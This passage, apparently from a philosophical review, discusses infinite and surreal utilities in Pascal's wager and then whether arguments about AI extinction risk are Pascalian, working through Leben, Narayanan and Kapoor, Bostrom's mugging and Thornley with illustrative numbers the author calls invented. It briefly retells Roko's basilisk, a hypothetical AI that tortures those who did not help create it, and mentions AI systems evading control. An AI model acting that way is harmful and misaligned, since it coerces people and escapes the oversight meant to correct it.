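Surreal utilities have the same effect, and they can also handle an infinitely bad hell. Let heaven be worth ω, the first infinite number the surreal system produces, and hell −ω. For the lapsed Catholic, theism is then worth 0.0098ω − 0.02ω, or −0.0102ω, and atheism is worth 0.0102ω. Atheism is therefore infinitely better, whereas with plain ∞ both totals were undefined.

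Chen and Rubio ask what surreal numbers add to Mougin and Sober's finite calculation. They imagine Theresa, who gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, and thinks each offers an afterlife worth ω. She bets on Odin. The advantage is 0.2ω, which is more than any finite amount, so no payment from the cult of Ra could change her mind. If heaven had a finite value, and money never lost its value to her, a large enough payment would. Surreal numbers therefore keep Pascal's idea that no earthly good compares with salvation, but not his idea that the evidence can be left out.

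Surreal utilities also create a difficulty that finite prizes and plain ∞ don't, because they allow infinite prizes of different sizes. If Pascal's heaven is worth ω and the atheist's reward under X-theology is worth ω², atheism has the higher expected utility even if X-theology has a probability of one in a billion. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, betting on a god with a probability of 0.1 who rewards atheists is better than betting on a god with a probability of 0.5, because the first god's reward is a larger infinity. A Pascalian who adopts surreal utilities must therefore defend a view about which infinite reward is bigger, as well as which is more probable.

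In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) tries to avoid putting a number on heaven by using relative utilities, which measure how good one outcome is compared with another, starting from some baseline. Salvation is infinitely good relative to a comfortable life if you would give up that life for any chance of salvation, however small, when losing the gamble would leave you with the baseline. This definition describes a preference between gambles and doesn't require an infinite quantity of happiness. Bartha's rule is to score every outcome relative to the best one and maximize the expected score. Salvation gets 1, and anything infinitely worse gets 0.

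This also lets him avoid Hájek's dilemma. A one-half chance of salvation scores half as much as certain salvation, and since heaven has no fixed value, no value such as ω + 1 exceeds it.

Here is his method applied to the lapsed Catholic, with hell only finitely bad:

| | God and P (0.0098) | No God and P (0.9702) | X (0.02) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theism | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0098 |
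| Atheism | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.0149 |

The coin no longer ties with any other option, and condition (3) applies again. If hell is infinitely bad, it becomes the baseline, and the scores in the middle column may change from 0 to 1. They change equally for the theist and the atheist, so atheism still leads by 0.0102.

Bartha discusses X-theology and agrees that someone who finds it probable enough should be an atheist. He calls this point "legitimate but not very troublesome for the Pascalian", since the wager still holds for people with the right probabilities. That is true, but Pascal had offered an argument for anyone who gives God any chance at all. Bartha also says that the simple wager needs every rival source of infinite reward to have a probability of zero, and that this is "both unjustified and implausible". He thus rejects the assumption Jordan had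 used to save the infinite wager. He instead asks the Pascalian to argue only that the rivals are less probable, which is easier.

In 2012 Bartha also asked which probabilities a person could settle on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he treats the wager as a series of decisions, in which each god's probability rises or falls depending on how good a bet that god seemed in the previous round. A set of probabilities passes his test only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that another round would leave it unchanged. Some sets pass, which gives Pascal a partial defence against the many-gods objection.

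In a simplified version of such a process, each round multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the expected score of the act it favours, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The lapsed Catholic initially thinks X-theology is about twice as probable as the combination of God and P-theology. The ratio rises to about four after one round and about 17 after two. For an agnostic who gives God's existence a probability of 1/2 but otherwise agrees with her, God and P-theology are about 25 times as probable as X-theology at the start and 600 times as probable after one round. Each becomes more settled on the act that looked better at the start.

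Mougin and Sober's second objection has a similar structure, since their anxious atheist could settle into either of two combinations of belief. An equilibrium test can show that the theist's position is stable, but it gives an atheist no reason to adopt that position if her own is stable too. The test also changes her probabilities because of the payoffs the hypotheses describe, without any new evidence that they are true.

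## The charge that AI-risk arguments are Pascalian

Some arguments about dangerous technology have the same form as Pascal's wager. According to them, a possible disaster is so bad that even a small chance of it should determine what we do. Philosophers noticed the resemblance decades ago in debates about genetics and the environment.

### Precedents in risk policy

In the 1970s, biologists learned to move genes between species, and some people wanted a total ban on the research. Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, examines what he calls the "doomsday scenario" argument for a ban. An experiment might conceivably produce a lethal strain of *E. coli* to which no human is resistant. According to the argument, if the probability of this isn't zero, the research must stop, because no benefit could justify risking human extinction.

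Stich answers that the same principle would forbid almost all science. The next compound a chemist makes could turn out to be a carcinogen that nobody can contain. He then points out the parallel with Pascal's wager. A jealous god might damn all and only Christians, so we "may be damned if we do and damned if we don't". Giving up the research could also end in disaster. If the climate changed, people might need to alter crops quickly to prevent a famine, and wouldn't know how.

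This is close to Mougin and Sober's first objection, which came sixteen years later. But Stich says only that both probabilities are above zero, whereas condition (3) is about which is larger. He does suggest how to get evidence about a disaster that has never happened. For a laboratory strain to cause an epidemic, somebody has to create a pathogen, and it has to escape, survive in nature and outcompete other microbes. Scientists can estimate the chances of escape and survival by experiment. If those are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the chance of an epidemic is at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the other two chances are.

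Neil Manson made a similar objection in 2002 to one version of the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry about health and the environment. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that his target, the "catastrophe principle", requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Manson replies that the precautions might cause a catastrophe too. Turner and Hartzell add that the obvious repair, requiring much more evidence of danger, would stop the principle from applying to the uncertain cases that people wanted it for.

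Jordan is friendlier to this kind of argument. He compares his finite wager with the case for acting on global warming before the evidence is conclusive, and finds "nothing objectionable in its decision-theoretic structure", though he grants that the probabilities are debatable. He is right about the structure, unless cutting emissions is about as likely to cause an equally large disaster. First Things' *Pascal’s Green Wager* objects that the economist Paul Krugman's version of the climate argument considers "only one edge of the probability curve". That objection seems weak for climate, because scientists have a good deal of evidence about what greenhouse gases do, and nobody has comparable evidence that emitting less of them would be catastrophic.

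### Leben's wager

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2020) accepts the comparison between AI and the wager and reasons from it. He begins with an argument against building AI: human extinction would be an infinite loss, and there is a plausible chance that AI would cause it, so the risk outweighs any finite benefit. Leben requires the chance to be plausible to exclude fears like that of the chemist Otto Rössler, who worried that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth.

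Leben then adds a possibility that this argument leaves out. Humanity might face a threat that it can't survive without superintelligent AI, and die out because nobody built it. He calls extinction by AI Catastrophe α and extinction for lack of AI Catastrophe β. If both are plausible, he says, their infinite losses "cancel each other out", leaving only the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease. He concludes that creating AI is always the better choice.

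Catastrophe β plays the same role as X-theology, but Leben's conclusion doesn't follow. If extinction is infinitely bad, building AI and not building it both have an expected utility of −∞. Ending poverty doesn't raise that value, so the two choices still tie.

If extinction is only finitely bad, the losses cancel only when α and β are equally probable. Suppose extinction is worth −1,000,000 and the benefits of AI are worth 1,000 if humanity survives. With α at 10% and β at 1%, building AI is worth −99,100 and not building it is worth −10,000. If the two probabilities are swapped, building is worth −9,010 and not building is worth −100,000. The choice therefore depends on how the two probabilities compare, but Leben never compares them because he treats every probability above his plausibility threshold alike.

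### Infinite stakes

More often, people dismiss arguments about AI risk by comparing them to the wager. They may mean that the stakes are infinite, that the probability is tiny, or that the arguments ignore opposite catastrophes.

All three complaints apply to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the online forum LessWrong that The New Republic retold in a 2026 review of Robert Wright's book *The God Test*. In it, a future AI eternally tortures everyone who failed to help create it. The punishment is endless, the story is wildly improbable, and it is just as easy to imagine an AI that tortures the people who did help. But an argument about AI risk need not have any of these features.

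The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to infinite stakes under the heading "Beware Pascal's wager". They write that some people consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. On that view, preventing extinction would always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely extinction was.

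That is a good objection to anyone who argues this way, but the case for reducing the risk can use ordinary numbers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. He writes that if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, counting only people alive now. If they could lower it by only one in a trillion, the same calculation would give less than a hundredth of a life.

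Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy. They mainly dispute the 1% estimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, complained that people dismiss arguments for resembling Pascal's without looking at the probabilities. One of his examples was cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. According to a summary of his post, a large payoff doesn't show that the payoff is improbable, or that other possibilities "will cancel with it". That is true, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are non-negligible in any particular case.

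### Tiny probabilities

Pascal's mugging is a finite version of the wager in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff dictates the choice. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, and promises in return to use magic powers to give him 10^18 extra happy days of life. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 10^16. If the wallet is worth one happy day, handing it over has an expected return of

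10^18 × 1/10^16 = 100 happy days

at a cost of one. Pascal apparently ought to pay. If he lowers the probability, the mugger can promise more.

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, the philosophers Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan give a "many muggers" reply, modeled on the many-gods objection. Pascal can discount the mugger's reward if he is just as likely to get such a reward by refusing. If both chances are 1 in 10^16, they cancel, and paying only loses him his wallet.

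The two probabilities have to be almost equal, though, because with these numbers Pascal should still pay if the mugger's story is a little over 1% more probable than its opposite. The mugger could argue that he has made a promise, while nobody has promised Pascal anything for refusing. Pascal therefore needs a reason to think that the promise doesn't make the mugger's story more probable.

In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen describes a version of Pascal's mugging in which a man claiming to be a stranded alien asks for $20 to repair his ship and promises to bring back utopia. Cohen would reply that if he gives his money to con artists, he will have none left when a real alien turns up. His reply relies on what everybody knows about strangers who tell extraordinary stories and ask for cash.

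Cohen thinks the case for stopping work on AI is a Pascal's mugging too. Defenders of that case usually answer that the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

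Even much lower estimates would be far above the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, and suggests that the worry about Pascalian reasoning becomes reasonable at around one in ten billion. Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* bases the cutoff on which probabilities people can reason about. Someone used to numbers can cope with 1 in 10,000 but is likely to get confused at 1 in a billion.

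Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the estimates are guesses. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

A good record wouldn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probabilities. The first reports them exactly, while the second never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger without anyone finding out.

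This is a strong reason to distrust the exact figures, but it doesn't show that the probability is tiny. Even the superforecasters' median is tens of millions of times greater than one in ten billion, and someone who thinks that nobody can estimate the risk has no basis for calling it negligible.

### Opposite catastrophes

Only one of the three complaints, the one about opposite catastrophes, comes from Mougin and Sober, because they granted Pascal that the prize is infinite and that his theology is probable.

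Cohen makes the same complaint about AI-risk arguments, saying that equally plausible stories support the opposite conclusion. He suggests that perhaps AI will lead to utopia and people ought to hurry to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but they leave the argument for a later essay. One reader commented that uncertainty ought to apply to their claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that restrictions would raise it.

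Nobody seems to have applied Mougin and Sober's test to AI in print, so the application that follows is new and its numbers are invented. Let V be the size of the catastrophe, q1 the chance that restricting AI averts it, and q2 the chance that restricting AI causes one as large. Let C be the ordinary cost of restriction, such as medicines that arrive later. Restriction beats proceeding only if

V(q1 − q2) > C

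A larger V makes C matter less, but it can't change which of q1 and q2 is larger. In the table, V is 8 billion lives.

| | q1 | q2 | V(q1 − q2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 2% | 0.5% | 120 million lives |
| q1 halved | 1% | 0.5% | 40 million lives |
| q2 doubled | 2% | 1% | 80 million lives |
| Both changes | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Two remote guesses | 3 in 10^10 | 1 in 10^10 | 1.6 lives |
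| The same guesses swapped | 1 in 10^10 | 3 in 10^10 | −1.6 lives |

With the starting estimates, restriction is the better choice as long as its downsides are less bad than the loss of 120 million lives. This conclusion is fairly robust, since if either estimate is wrong by a factor of two, restriction is still better unless its downsides are enormous. If both estimates are wrong in the direction unfavourable to restriction, it loses its advantage.

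The remote guesses support a gain of 1.6 lives, and almost any policy would cause that many deaths. If someone raised V to 10^16 by counting future generations, the gain would become two million lives. But if the guesses could just as easily have been reversed, the result could just as easily have been a loss of two million. Similarly, a better heaven made Pascal's advice no more attractive to the lapsed Catholic.

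Without evidence, the percentages in the table are no better than the remote guesses. In Mougin and Sober's example, Professor Smith could act on Fred's threat because she knew how people who make threats behave. Supporters of restriction need comparable knowledge, such as how often AI systems evade control and whether a treaty would hold. So do opponents who say that restriction would let reckless developers take the lead or leave humanity helpless in a future pandemic. These questions are hard, but people can investigate them, and Stich's method of estimating the separate steps could at least put limits on some of the answers.

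The opposite catastrophe also has to be as large as the first. If AI would bring utopia and a restriction would delay it by ten years, the delay belongs in C. The restriction would cause a catastrophe of size V only if it made humanity lose utopia for good, which is harder to argue than a delay.

### The chance of making a difference

Irving's 50% is the chance of catastrophe, not q1, which is the chance that a catastrophe would occur without restriction and that restriction would prevent it. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% and restriction would prevent one catastrophe in 25, q1 is 2%. A high chance of catastrophe makes a high q1 possible but doesn't guarantee it.

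Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, makes this point with another mugger. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger promises to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he answers that the probability of hell is 50%. He is right about the probability, but you should still keep your wallet, because the chance that he can affect the coin is tiny.

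Thornley nevertheless thinks that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to act on, since most of his readers are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. One commenter on his post notes that the argument is usually about what governments should do, and governments can make more difference than one person. Another points out that many small contributions can add up to a large one. If 10,000 people together lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, each would on average have lowered it by one in a million, which amounts to 8,000 expected lives.

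However, adding people's efforts together doesn't remove q2. If those 10,000 people also made AI more capable, and so raised the risk by two percentage points, the average contribution would be a loss of 8,000 lives. Gowers's 0.1% must likewise be the net figure after subtracting any harm the mathematicians might do.

### Belief and action

Mougin and Sober's second objection doesn't apply to arguments about AI risk. Pascal asked people to adopt a belief for the good it would do them, and anyone who accepts that kind of reason can adopt X-theology for its comfort instead. People who argue for restricting AI ask others to act on evidence about what AI is likely to do. A woman frightened by their argument might feel better if she believed AI was harmless, but the argument doesn't justify believing things because they are comforting. Her belief also wouldn't make AI safer, whereas under Pascal's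 theology her belief in God determines whether she goes to heaven.

The objection would apply again if somebody urged researchers to believe in a high risk because the belief would make them careful, since a less frightening belief might make them just as careful. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that claiming a high probability of doom has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause. If so, those people have a prudential reason to hold the belief, but that reason should not affect anyone's estimate of q1.
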